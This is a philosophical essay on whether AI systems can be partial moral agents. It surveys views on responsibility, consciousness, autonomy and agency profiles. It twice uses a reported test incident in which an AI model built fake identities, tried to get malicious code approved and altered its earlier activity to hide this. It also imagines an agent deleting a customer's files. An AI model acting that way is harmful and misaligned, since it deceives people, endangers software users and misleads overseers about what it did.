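# Open questions about treating artificial systems as partial moral agents

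## Moral agency and what it would mean to grant part of it

A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does. Ordinary adults are the standard example. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether a machine could be one too. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) found that most of this literature is about which conditions an artificial entity must meet to count as a moral agent. That question invites a yes or a no, but some philosophers prefer an answer in between, partial moral agency, on which a machine could have some of the capacities or responsibilities of a moral agent but not all of them. Anyone who accepts this view has to say how to assess a machine's autonomy, how to assign blame for its actions, and how courts, regulators and other institutions should treat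 it.

These questions now arise in real incidents involving AI agents, which are models given a goal and tools for acting on their own. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie notes that after other incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported themselves, nobody has ascribed the systems' actions to anyone, including the company or the developers who set up the tests. A person who behaved like Mythos 5 would deserve blame. Whether anyone deserves it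 here depends partly on facts about the system and partly on the meanings of a few words that people often use interchangeably.

### Agents, moral agents, moral patients, legal persons

An agent acts in pursuit of goals, based on how it represents the world. Fourie cites a similar definition from the philosopher Christian List, in which an agent has states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. This is a fairly low bar, which a toddler meets by dragging a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits. The word "agent" on its own implies nothing about morality.

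A toddler is an agent but not a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, explains that toddlers can act but lack moral concepts such as wrongness, so they cannot refrain from doing something because it is wrong. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws the same distinction for animals. It defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. Animals can have free will in this sense and still largely lack the moral cognition that responsibility requires. Causing harm does not make something a moral agent either, since a young child and a storm can both cause a fire.

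Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", but she also lists other things writers have meant by the term, including having obligations, being accountable, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. It seems possible to have at least some of these without the others, which is one reason the idea of a partial moral agent makes sense.

A moral patient, such as the toddler, is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes agents, who have responsibilities, from patients, who have rights because harm to them matters. Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler points out that this could be false. If being a patient requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system,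 and being a moral agent does not, then a system could have duties to others even though nobody had duties to it.

Finally, a legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, enter contracts, and sue in its own name. The company itself has no conscious experience, though its employees do. Philosophers have long disputed whether a company is also a moral agent, a question company law does not need to settle. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine the acts of individuals into a decision that belongs to the corporation. Manuel Velasquez answered that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

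Fourie distinguishes two kinds of legal status. Legal personhood is having rights and duties, and legal agency is the ability to change rights and duties by acting. A child is a legal person but generally cannot sign a binding contract. A legislature could therefore make an AI agent a limited kind of legal person without settling whether it is a moral agent, and a finding that it was a moral agent would not by itself show that it could suffer.

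### What "responsible" can mean

Moral responsibility for an action is different from having a duty, causing an outcome or being legally liable. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers because it is her duty to protect them, while a storm is responsible for a broken roof only in the sense that it caused the damage. A firm may be liable for a faulty product, meaning that it has a legal duty to pay for or answer for the harm, even if it is not morally at fault. Moral responsibility itself also has more than one kind.

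One way to divide moral responsibility comes from an argument about bad upbringings. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, a dictator's son whose father raised him to be a sadist. JoJo tortures his subjects and is happy to be that kind of man. His cruelty is his own in every ordinary sense, but he cannot see that it is wrong, and Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson replied to Wolf in 1996 by separating two kinds of judgment. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses what that person values. Holding the person accountable also involves making demands and responding adversely when the person fails to meet them. Adverse treatment hurts, so accountability raises questions of fairness that attribution does not. On this division, JoJo's cruelty is plainly attributable to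 him, but it may be unfair to hold him accountable for it.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) added a third kind, answerability, which concerns the reasons an agent takes to justify its actions. In a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, he tied each kind to its own object and emotions. The table follows Talbert's (2016) review of that book.

| Kind of responsibility | What others assess | What the agent needs | Typical responses |
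|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Cares or commitments that the act expresses | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | Judgment | The ability to weigh reasons for the act against reasons for the alternative | Approval, disapproval |
| Accountability | Regard for others | The ability to take up another's point of view, or to feel what another feels | Gratitude, anger |

Shoemaker distinguishes answerability from accountability with two stories about a marriage. In the first, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every year and misses all her hints. She is disappointed and eventually stops hoping. In the second, Martha discovers that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable in the first story and accountable in the second, where he has broken a basic demand of the relationship and Martha,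 in her anger, aims to sanction him.

Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, denies that there are two kinds of responsibility. If Martha finally snaps about the carnations and shouts at George, he is still the same man doing the same thing, so his responsibility cannot have changed in kind. Carnations and affairs differ only in how serious the failure is. Smith also denies that something can be attributable to a person who is not answerable for it. Severe obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal of what a person does, but nobody calls a woman a coward when the disorder makes her too afraid of contamination to leave the house. Smith thinks this is because she is not answerable for the fear. On Smith's view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and everything else concerns how strongly to respond.

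On Shoemaker's view, an artificial system could be responsible in one way and not in another. Smith's view implies that a system that could not be answerable for its conduct would not be morally responsible at all, however much its behaviour seemed to reveal about its character. Part of the disagreement may be hard to settle, since Smith concedes that she sees no way to prove either that all our deepest emotional attachments rest on judgments about reasons or that some do not.

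Even so, anyone who uses the three labels has to make a specific claim about a machine. In the case of the deception in the Mythos 5 test, they have to ask whether it expressed anything the model cares about, whether the model could give the reasons on which it acted rather than a plausible story produced afterwards, and whether resentment or a sanction would be a fitting response. A person might answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

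### Four ways of being partial

The word "partial" is as unclear as "responsible". A machine might be a partial moral agent in degree, kind, domain or share, and each has a familiar human counterpart.

An older child's moral agency is partial in degree. A ten-year-old knows that stealing a classmate's money is wrong and can hand it back for that reason, but may not notice that a running joke is making somebody miserable. The child has less reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Adults don't have this capacity perfectly either, and the most influential account, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires only a moderate amount for moral responsibility, meaning an understandable pattern of recognising reasons, some of them moral. So a capacity can come in degrees while the status that depends on it does not, just as eyesight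 varies continuously but a person either has a driving licence or doesn't. Anyone who calls a machine a moral agent to a low degree therefore still has to say whether it bears a little responsibility or none.

Psychopaths are a different case because they lack a particular capacity. On Shoemaker's account, as Talbert describes it, they have characters, so disdain for their cruelty is fitting. But they have serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons, which puts them largely outside answerability. They also lack the empathy needed to understand what an angry victim is trying to convey, so they are not accountable. Shoemaker suggests that some autistic people may be answerable without being accountable, and that some people with mild intellectual disabilities may be accountable without being answerable. If he is right, these cases do not fall on a single scale, and asking how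 much of a moral agent someone is would be the wrong question.

Not everyone accepts this picture of the psychopath. Talbert suspects that one kind of anger, properly part of blame, responds to cruelty whether or not the cruel person could ever understand it. Semler mentions the possibility that psychopaths are moral agents, but bad ones.

Agency can be partial by domain, as with a licensed trainee who is fully responsible for only some of her work. Suppose a junior doctor may prescribe ordinary drugs on her own authority but may operate only under supervision. She is as responsible for careless prescribing as any other doctor, but her supervisor bears much of the responsibility for what happens in the operating theatre. This limit comes from her role, not from any deficiency in her as a moral agent. A machine's limit might instead lie in its competence. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that stock-trading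 programs, clinical decision systems and the Go-playing program AlphaGo could meet a standard requirement of practical rationality within the domains they were built for. But practical rationality falls short of moral competence, because a system could be excellent at choosing means to an end without any understanding of why the end might be wrong.

The last case is the committee member, whose agency is partial because it is shared. Five people vote to open a bridge they know is unsafe, and it collapses. Each bears responsibility for something that none of them did alone. Blame need not be divided among them, since all five may be fully blameworthy. Philosophers also disagree about whether the committee bears any responsibility beyond that of its members. Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people cannot be morally responsible, but that a group with a decision procedure can.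 H. D. Lewis, writing shortly after the Second World War, insisted that only individuals act and answer for their actions.

The last two cases do not carry over directly to machines, because the trainee and the committee member are already full moral agents and only their share of responsibility is partial. The committee's calculator also contributed to the vote, but it bears none of the blame. Saying that an AI system is responsible within its domain, or jointly with its developer, therefore presupposes that it can bear responsibility at all. This has to be shown separately, by pointing to capacities the system has to some degree or of some kind.

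### Three questions and what they depend on

Only part of each of the three practical questions depends on whether the system is a moral agent.

"Autonomy" has two meanings here. Operational autonomy is how far a system works without human instruction, approval or correction, and an engineer can study it without taking a view about morality. Self-governance means acting on goals and reasons that are one's own in the sense moral responsibility requires, so asking whether a system governs itself is already asking whether it is a moral agent.

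Blame is a response to a wrong, and to be blameworthy is to deserve that response. Whether a machine is blameworthy depends on whether it is at least partly a moral agent. For the developer who built the model, the deployer who put it into service and the user who gave it a task, the question is what each of them knew and could have prevented. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may not be blameworthy if they had no reason to expect one.

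Operational autonomy affects whom we can reasonably blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in what a system does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. This may create a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to be responsible for a harm but no person meets the conditions for responsibility. Proposing to fill the gap by blaming the machine again raises the question of whether the machine is a moral agent.

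Institutions have the most freedom to proceed without settling whether a system is a moral agent. Fourie observes that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it doesn't meet the demanding requirements of moral agency, and the law already treats companies this way. Legislators could make deployers liable for whatever their systems do, or give a system some legal duties of its own, for reasons unrelated to its inner life. Behdadi and Munthe propose a similar shift in the philosophical debate. Instead of searching for the conditions of moral agency, they would ask how far people should include artificial entities in practices that normally assume it, such as ascribing responsibility.

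The exception is any institution justified by giving wrongdoers what they deserve. A court that punished a system because it deserved to suffer would need the system to be a moral agent that can suffer, whereas a regulator could shut the system down to prevent further damage without assuming that it deserved anything.

Current writers disagree sharply about whether a machine could be a moral agent at all. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models do not qualify, because they do not own their outputs as commitments or produce them for reasons. Semler argues that even a machine without consciousness could in principle meet the conditions.

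## Whether a machine could meet the conditions for moral agency

A machine could more easily qualify as a moral agent if moral agency did not require a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004) defended such a view, which they called "mind-less morality", in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They count something as an agent if it meets three criteria, none of which involves beliefs, feelings or free will. It must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

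Whether something meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to describe. For example, a spam filter might retrain itself overnight on the messages its owner has deleted. If we describe only which messages reach the inbox, the filter is adaptable, because last month it let through a kind of advertisement that it now blocks. If we also describe the learning algorithm, the filter is one fixed rule applied to more and more data, so at that level it hasn't adapted. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the filter is an agent at the first level but not at the second.

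Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They define good and evil by a threshold on the features being considered. For a drug pump that adjusts its own dosing, the threshold might be a maximum hourly dose. The pump is good if it always stays within the limit and evil if it ever exceeds it. Animals and organisations can also be moral agents under this definition.

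According to *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. They do not conclude that the pump is responsible. They use "accountable" in a much weaker sense than Shoemaker, who reserves the word for agents that can grasp another person's point of view or feelings.

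Véliz objects that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as a fit target for praise and blame, so it makes no sense to speak of a moral agent that is never responsible. Floridi and Sanders accused their critics of confusing two tasks, identifying a moral agent and evaluating it. The tasks do differ, since investigators can find out that the pump, not the nurse, delivered an overdose before anyone asks about fault. But they have found only the source of the harm, and they could report it without the word "moral". *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also raised the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The mindless definition does not answer that question.

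Floridi and Sanders's three criteria are also less precise than they look. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use them to test for basic agency and conclude that a bacterium passes and current AI fails. They take autonomy to involve some self-determination and expect an agent to adapt in pursuit of its own aims, whereas Floridi and Sanders define autonomy and adaptability only in terms of changes of state.

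### A machine that feels nothing

Semler keeps the usual, stricter definition of a moral agent. She imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, so it doesn't feel anything, and asks whether the robot could still be a moral agent. It may have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available for memory, reasoning and other uses. Semler argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires.

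To act, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions that cause its behaviour in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desire is harder, since wanting something often does have a feel, and some theories tie desire to the pleasure of getting what one wants. Semler replies that this pleasure is an effect of satisfying the desire, so it cannot be the desire itself, and that a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling anything about it. She is less sure about ultimate goals. The teacher wants the marker so that she can share what she knows, and she may ultimately want a state of fulfilment that does feel like something. Semler's examples also all come from conscious people, who feel at least some of their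 desires, so they don't show that a being could have desires without feeling any of them.

The robot also needs moral concepts, such as wrongness, and other concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Raffaele Rodogno raises the main objection, comparing wrongness with the colour red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light could say many correct things about colours. Rodogno thinks she still could not grasp why some colours go with calm or tiredness, because the connection depends on how the colours look. He argues that someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part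 of the meaning of "wrong".

Semler answers that the blind woman does have the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger because it is associated with fire and blood. Nobody fully grasps any concept, and a moral agent only needs to grasp enough to know its obligations. People already think about other people's pain without feeling it. A robot could know that pain is bad, that those in pain want it to stop, and how pain changes their behavior.

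On Semler's account, reasons-responsiveness requires an agent to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and decide differently when those features change. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower, harmless one. He might notice the bystander but fail to see the injury as a reason to take the slower route. Or he might know that injuries count against an action but be bad at recognising when someone is hurt. Semler argues that a robot could meet all three requirements, since it could identify pain from its neural signs and choose its route accordingly.

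Véliz objects that an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels the pull of that reason. Semler replies that people often make moral decisions this way, but that it doesn't follow that every agent must. If we learned that feelings had played no part in a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings also lead people astray, as when fear or frustration makes a soldier act badly.

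A person could still apply moral rules correctly without seeing why they hold, so Semler adds moral understanding as a separate requirement. She borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, reason from the explanation to the verdict and back, and do the same for a similar case. None of these reasoning abilities obviously requires feeling.

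Véliz's subtler objection is that an agent must have felt some pain, though not every kind, to have any idea of what harm is. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler doubts that people reach moral understanding by extending their own experience in this way. Someone who has felt only ordinary sadness does not know from it what depression is like, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise them for thinking that they did. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

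Still, Mel and the people who worry about octopuses have all felt something. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative. She concludes that those who disagree must now explain why only feeling makes moral understanding possible.

People often help others because it feels good or because they would feel guilty if they didn't, so a robot with all four capacities but without such feelings might lack any motive to do the right thing. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, one version of which holds that people do everything for their own pleasure. If a person can keep a promise simply because it is right, moral motivation does not always aim at a feeling, and a robot could likewise want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since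 satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

This is a better answer to egoists than to Véliz, who follows David Hume. Hume claimed that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally and that some passion is always needed. A woman moved by sympathy can act entirely for a stranger's sake, with no thought of how she will feel afterwards, and Hume would still say that a feeling moved her. So the disagreement is again about what counts as a desire. The robot can have desires if a desire is any state that moves an agent towards a goal, but not if only a feeling can move an agent.

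### The case for requiring consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma sets out the traditional account that Semler resists. On this account, people and dogs both act, while trees do not, but only people can deliberate on reasons. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Himma divides this knowledge into several abilities: having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the wrongness of harming people without cause, recognising the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. For instance, the agent must see that a rule against killing covers pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger.

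Himma grants that these conditions do not mention consciousness, but he thinks they presuppose it. His argument about accountability is that praise and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can feel things like pride and shame. This explains why scolding a robot would be pointless, but a response can be fitting even if its target will never feel it, as when a biographer blames a dead man for his cruelty. Semler accepts that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place with a machine that cannot be happy, but holds that the machine could still be praiseworthy. Himma's defenders could reply that the dead man was once able to feel shame and the machine never was, which would make the dispute partly about the purpose of blame.

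Véliz argues more directly that moral agency requires the capacity to feel. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Her moral zombies behave just as people do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but they feel no guilt, joy or sympathy. They could do harm, but that isn't enough to make them moral agents, since a hurricane can do harm too. Véliz concludes that we can't make sense of them as moral agents, because a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Its supposed values would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason if it has never felt pain.

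Semler describes the same creature and draws the opposite conclusion. Her zombie has hurt someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. It doesn't know what being hurt feels like, but Semler cannot see why that one gap should outweigh its understanding of the wrong and its offer to make amends.

James Moor distinguishes explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions for themselves, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. An explicit agent that was not a full one would be a partial moral agent. Véliz argues that such an agent is impossible because nothing without feelings could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

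Véliz draws her human evidence from psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to talk about moral arguments but lack moral emotions. She thinks this lack is why they cannot appreciate morality. Semler notes that psychopaths are good at representing what other people feel but bad at feeling it with them, which seems to fit Véliz's view. But they also have many problems governing their own conduct rationally, so it is hard to tell how much of their moral failure comes from the missing feelings.

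Other parts of Véliz's case depend on what algorithms could do in 2021. She wrote that people cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. One of her examples is software that found recruits for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor postcodes who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software could not wonder whether this was right, or quit. A current language model can discuss whether such targeting is right, and it will often change its answer or decline a task when a user gives it a reason. Véliz can still deny that the model takes the reason as a reason, but she would now have to base that denial on its lack of feeling rather than on an inability to discuss reasons or change its response.

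Véliz thinks that no set of rules can capture morality, so a machine without feelings will always rely on stand-ins for what matters. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might program it never to make anyone cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. Adding an exception for vaccines would fix only that case. If Véliz is right, machines without feelings should keep making moral mistakes in unfamiliar situations that people with ordinary feelings handle well, and researchers could test whether they do.

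Frequent failures of that kind would support her view, but success would not refute it, because a perfect moral zombie would by definition behave exactly like a person. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, treats this as a reason to drop the requirement of inner experience. We cannot verify other people's experiences either, so he would judge moral agency by how a system functions. But moral agency could require consciousness even if nobody could check for it.

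Véliz also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and deploy them escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it is not evidence about whether they are.

### Whether language models commit themselves to anything

Keshet makes a narrower argument about the language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. A woman who promises to return a book can later see that she has failed and recognise the failure as her own. To do this, she needs what Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, meaning that her thoughts are about things for her, whether or not anyone else interprets them. She must also be able to regard her actions as her own. Keshet argues that language models meet neither condition and so are not responsible for anything.

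He explains intrinsic intentionality by contrasting it with a thermometer reading. People take a reading of 22°C to be about the temperature of the room, but it isn't about anything for the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty. A man who thinks he sees a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, which is a different kind of failure.

Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer because of how they produce text. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system then picks one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the system picks at random in those proportions, it will answer "yes" on about seven runs in ten. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because a random draw does not involve endorsing one answer over the other. He says the same of models that write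 out several lines of reasoning before answering, because they may pick the most common or most consistent conclusion but do not weigh the alternatives as competing reasons.

Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this matters little to his argument. An operator can remove the randomness by setting the system to take the most probable token every time, and his view of the model would stay the same. His more important claim is that nothing means anything to the model. He supports it partly by describing training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of human texts and so picks up patterns in language without grasping what the words refer to. He adds that models do not sample during training, but this is true only of the first stage. Developers usually go on to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model does sample, producing whole answers or carrying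 out tasks, and the results change how it behaves afterwards. Success at tasks therefore shapes models' behaviour, as patterns in text do, though this doesn't show that models make commitments.

Functionalists have a more basic reply, which is that a state counts as a belief or a commitment because of its causal role. On this view, describing a model's arithmetic no more rules out commitments than describing neurons does. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. Many functionalists could agree, since they also care about how a system is organised inside. To refute them, Keshet would have to say what a thought needs, besides the right organisation, to mean something to the thinker. He leaves this open and allows that it could be something physical.

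Keshet's most concrete evidence is that models are inconsistent. A model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, and Keshet thinks it cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can hold them to what they said. Researchers could test whether a model keeps to a principle it has stated when dropping it would make a task easier, and whether it gives up one of two conflicting statements after seeing both. In the cyber-security test, the Mythos 5 model altered its earlier activity when someone challenged it. A person who did that would be treating the activity as her own and as open to criticism. A model might instead be using a learned tactic for getting past an obstacle, and the proposed tests could help distinguish between these explanations.

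Semler and Keshet disagree less than they seem to. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) concludes that machines could in principle be moral agents, but that existing systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. Formosa and colleagues also doubt that current systems are agents, but leave open whether future ones could have limited moral agency without consciousness. Whether such a machine would have claims of its own is a separate question. One can therefore consistently hold that moral agency does not require consciousness and that today's language models are not moral agents.

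Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent in the thesis. The actions of a deontic moral agent can be morally wrong, while a responsible moral agent can also be responsible for what it does. An agent that was only deontic would be a partial moral agent in a fairly clear sense, because it could do wrong without being to blame.

### A profile of agency

Knowing that a machine is not a moral agent doesn't tell us how far it falls short or in what respect. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes comparing agents more finely by rating each on five dimensions.

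Goal-directedness means seeking certain states in many different situations and restoring them after a disturbance. A highly goal-directed system also predicts the outcome of each action and picks the best, while a simpler one repeats whatever has worked before. Autonomy means being able to start acting without anyone intervening, and a highly autonomous system relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Direct impact on the world, which Dung calls efficacy, means having effects without a person in between. Long-term planning means taking steps that depend on one another, and a system scores higher the further ahead it can plan. Acting for reasons requires more, though Dung suggests that it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

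The ratings below apply these criteria to three examples. They are illustrative and not Dung's own. The AI agent is a system like Mythos 5 in the cyber-security test.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Dog | Current AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: restores one temperature | At least minimal, perhaps high | At least minimal, perhaps high: tries another method when one fails |
| Autonomy | Minimal: turns on the heating by itself but learns nothing | High: starts its own activities and acquires new preferences | Mixed: waits for a task, then works alone |
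| Direct impact on the world | High, but only on the heating | High | High in software, low in the physical world |
| Long-term planning | None | Low | Moderate to high: carries out schemes with many steps |
| Acting for reasons | None | Low or none: may have beliefs but probably cannot reflect on its reasons | Disputed: can state and revise reasons, but these may not explain what it did |

Dung measures impact by how little help a system needs, so a thermostat wired to a boiler scores well because it needs none. He ranks one system above another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the dog is more of an agent than the thermostat. Neither the dog nor the AI agent ranks above the other, because the AI agent plans much further ahead but the dog acts without a prompt.

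Dung rated language models low on autonomy and impact because they produced only text, and only when prompted. Giving the same model tools and a long task raises both ratings without changing the model itself, which suggests that these two dimensions matter little for moral agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has very little direct impact but is as much a moral agent as anyone.

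Of Dung's five criteria, only acting for reasons bears directly on moral agency, and it covers all reasons, moral or not. Planning and goal-directedness make a system more capable, and more dangerous if its goals are bad, but they don't make it answerable for anything. Dung deliberately leaves out moral agency. He also leaves out consciousness, so that people who disagree about whether a system feels anything can still agree on its profile across the criteria.

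### The guide-dog comparison

The philosopher John Sullins has used the example of dogs to suggest that a machine could bear part of the responsibility for what it does, an argument Balogh (2019) sets out in *Probing Networked Agency*. People have bred and trained dogs for their own purposes for so long that we can think of dogs as a technology. When a guide dog serves a blind person well, people praise both the trainer and the dog. Sullins infers that moral agency can be spread over a network that includes the breeder, the trainer, the user and the dog. An autonomous robot could then be part of such a network, although Balogh notes that he does not endorse the comparison outright.

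Balogh accepts that the dog bears some responsibility but denies that the robot does, because dogs have a nature that existed before anyone trained them, while people made everything about the robot. This nature is why dogs of one breed behave alike even in very different homes. Balogh answers the objection that breeding and training are a kind of programming by saying that trainers work on a nature they did not create and can never fully remove. Evolution could be said to have designed the dog, but as far as anyone can show, it did not intend anything.

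Her argument is weaker for machines that learn. Drawing on work by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, she answers that human coders wrote the robot's instructions, set up its learning process, and have complete knowledge of its circuits. That is a poor description of a large language model. Its developers can list every arithmetic operation in it and still be unable to predict much of what it will do. Having a nature that people did not make is weak evidence of responsibility, since wasps have such a nature and are not morally responsible. Being engineered might also undermine a machine's responsibility by making its goals somebody else's, but that is a question about self-governance.

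Sullins and Balogh both assume that the guide dog bears some moral responsibility, which is the weakest part of the comparison. By Himma's account, a dog cannot deliberate on reasons at all. If a guide dog leads its owner into traffic, the trainer retrains it or finds it another home, and resenting the dog would be a mistake. People praise dogs to reinforce good behaviour and out of affection, but they may also admire a dog's patience or loyalty, which in Shoemaker's terms would be attributability at most. The comparison could therefore support admiring a machine for its character, if it had one, but not holding it to account.

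### Asking which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe propose setting all these conditions aside and asking which human practices should include machines. This would let people decide about one practice at a time, without waiting for the dispute over consciousness to end. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files. The company could make the agent explain each step it took, criticise the explanation so that the agent does better next time, and withdraw its access to customer files if it doesn't. All of this might work whether or not the agent feels anything. The approach also lets people include a machine in part without first settling how much of a moral agent it is.

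Véliz finds the proposal unsatisfying because people have practical reasons for asking what machines are. If AI systems are not moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. If they are, we should treat them accordingly, which might include giving them rights. Her point holds for some practices but not for others. The decision to withdraw the agent's access depends on what it is likely to do next, which engineers can study directly. But whether the customer should resent the agent depends on whether it acted for reasons it could have rejected. If the company offers her an apology from the agent instead of apologizing itself, she will also want to know whether the agent can mean it.

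## The kind of autonomy that responsibility requires

An AI agent might have all the capacities that Semler requires of a moral agent and still want to apologise for its mistakes only because its developer trained it to. Some philosophers think that getting its motives from training would keep the agent from being responsible for anything, however well it reasoned. They say that the agent lacks autonomy in the sense of self-governance, as distinct from operational autonomy.

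The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described self-governance as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with operational autonomy. It warns that risks to people increase as users give an AI agent more control.

A controller might run a chemical plant for months with nobody on site, reading the sensors, adjusting the valves, and learning to compensate as the pumps wear out. It has a great deal of operational autonomy but no self-governance, since it cannot consider whether the plant should be making the chemical at all. A call-centre employee may have self-governance but little operational autonomy. She reads from a script, a supervisor listens to every call, and she needs approval for each refund. But she can come to think that the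 script misleads elderly customers and refuse to read it, and if she reads it anyway she may deserve some blame. Another year without supervision would not give the controller her capacity for self-governance. Similarly, requiring a deployer's approval for every step would not change an AI agent's goals or its ability to question them.

### Goals that engineers install

Critics of machine responsibility usually name a capacity, such as consciousness, and argue that machines lack it. Engineers can answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this exchange by supposing that robots have everything: consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on their values and adopt the ones with the best reasons behind them. They argue that a robot could still fail to be a moral agent because of how it came to have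 these capacities. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on a goal that others installed and that it cannot shed, unless it arranged this itself.
3. Engineers have to install at least one goal in any robot, because a robot without goals would do nothing.
4. The robot cannot shed this goal, which also guides what it learns later.
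5. So the robot is not autonomous, and not responsible, in whatever it does because of this goal.

Shedding a goal means getting rid of it or greatly weakening it, though not necessarily at will. A smoker who cannot simply stop craving cigarettes may still be able to shed the craving by signing up at a clinic.

For the third step, Hakli and Mäkelä point to reinforcement learning. Engineers write a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the robot learns whatever behaviour scores well. The robot may do things that the engineers could not have predicted, but they chose what it was learning to achieve.

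This description fits a large language model less well. The reward function is part of the software that trains the model, not part of the finished model. Training leaves the model with tendencies, some of which its developers may not have wanted or even noticed. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the model still cannot get rid of those tendencies. That may be true, but it is a claim about what particular models can do, and evidence could disprove it. A model that could choose its own further training might lose a tendency much as the smoker loses her craving.

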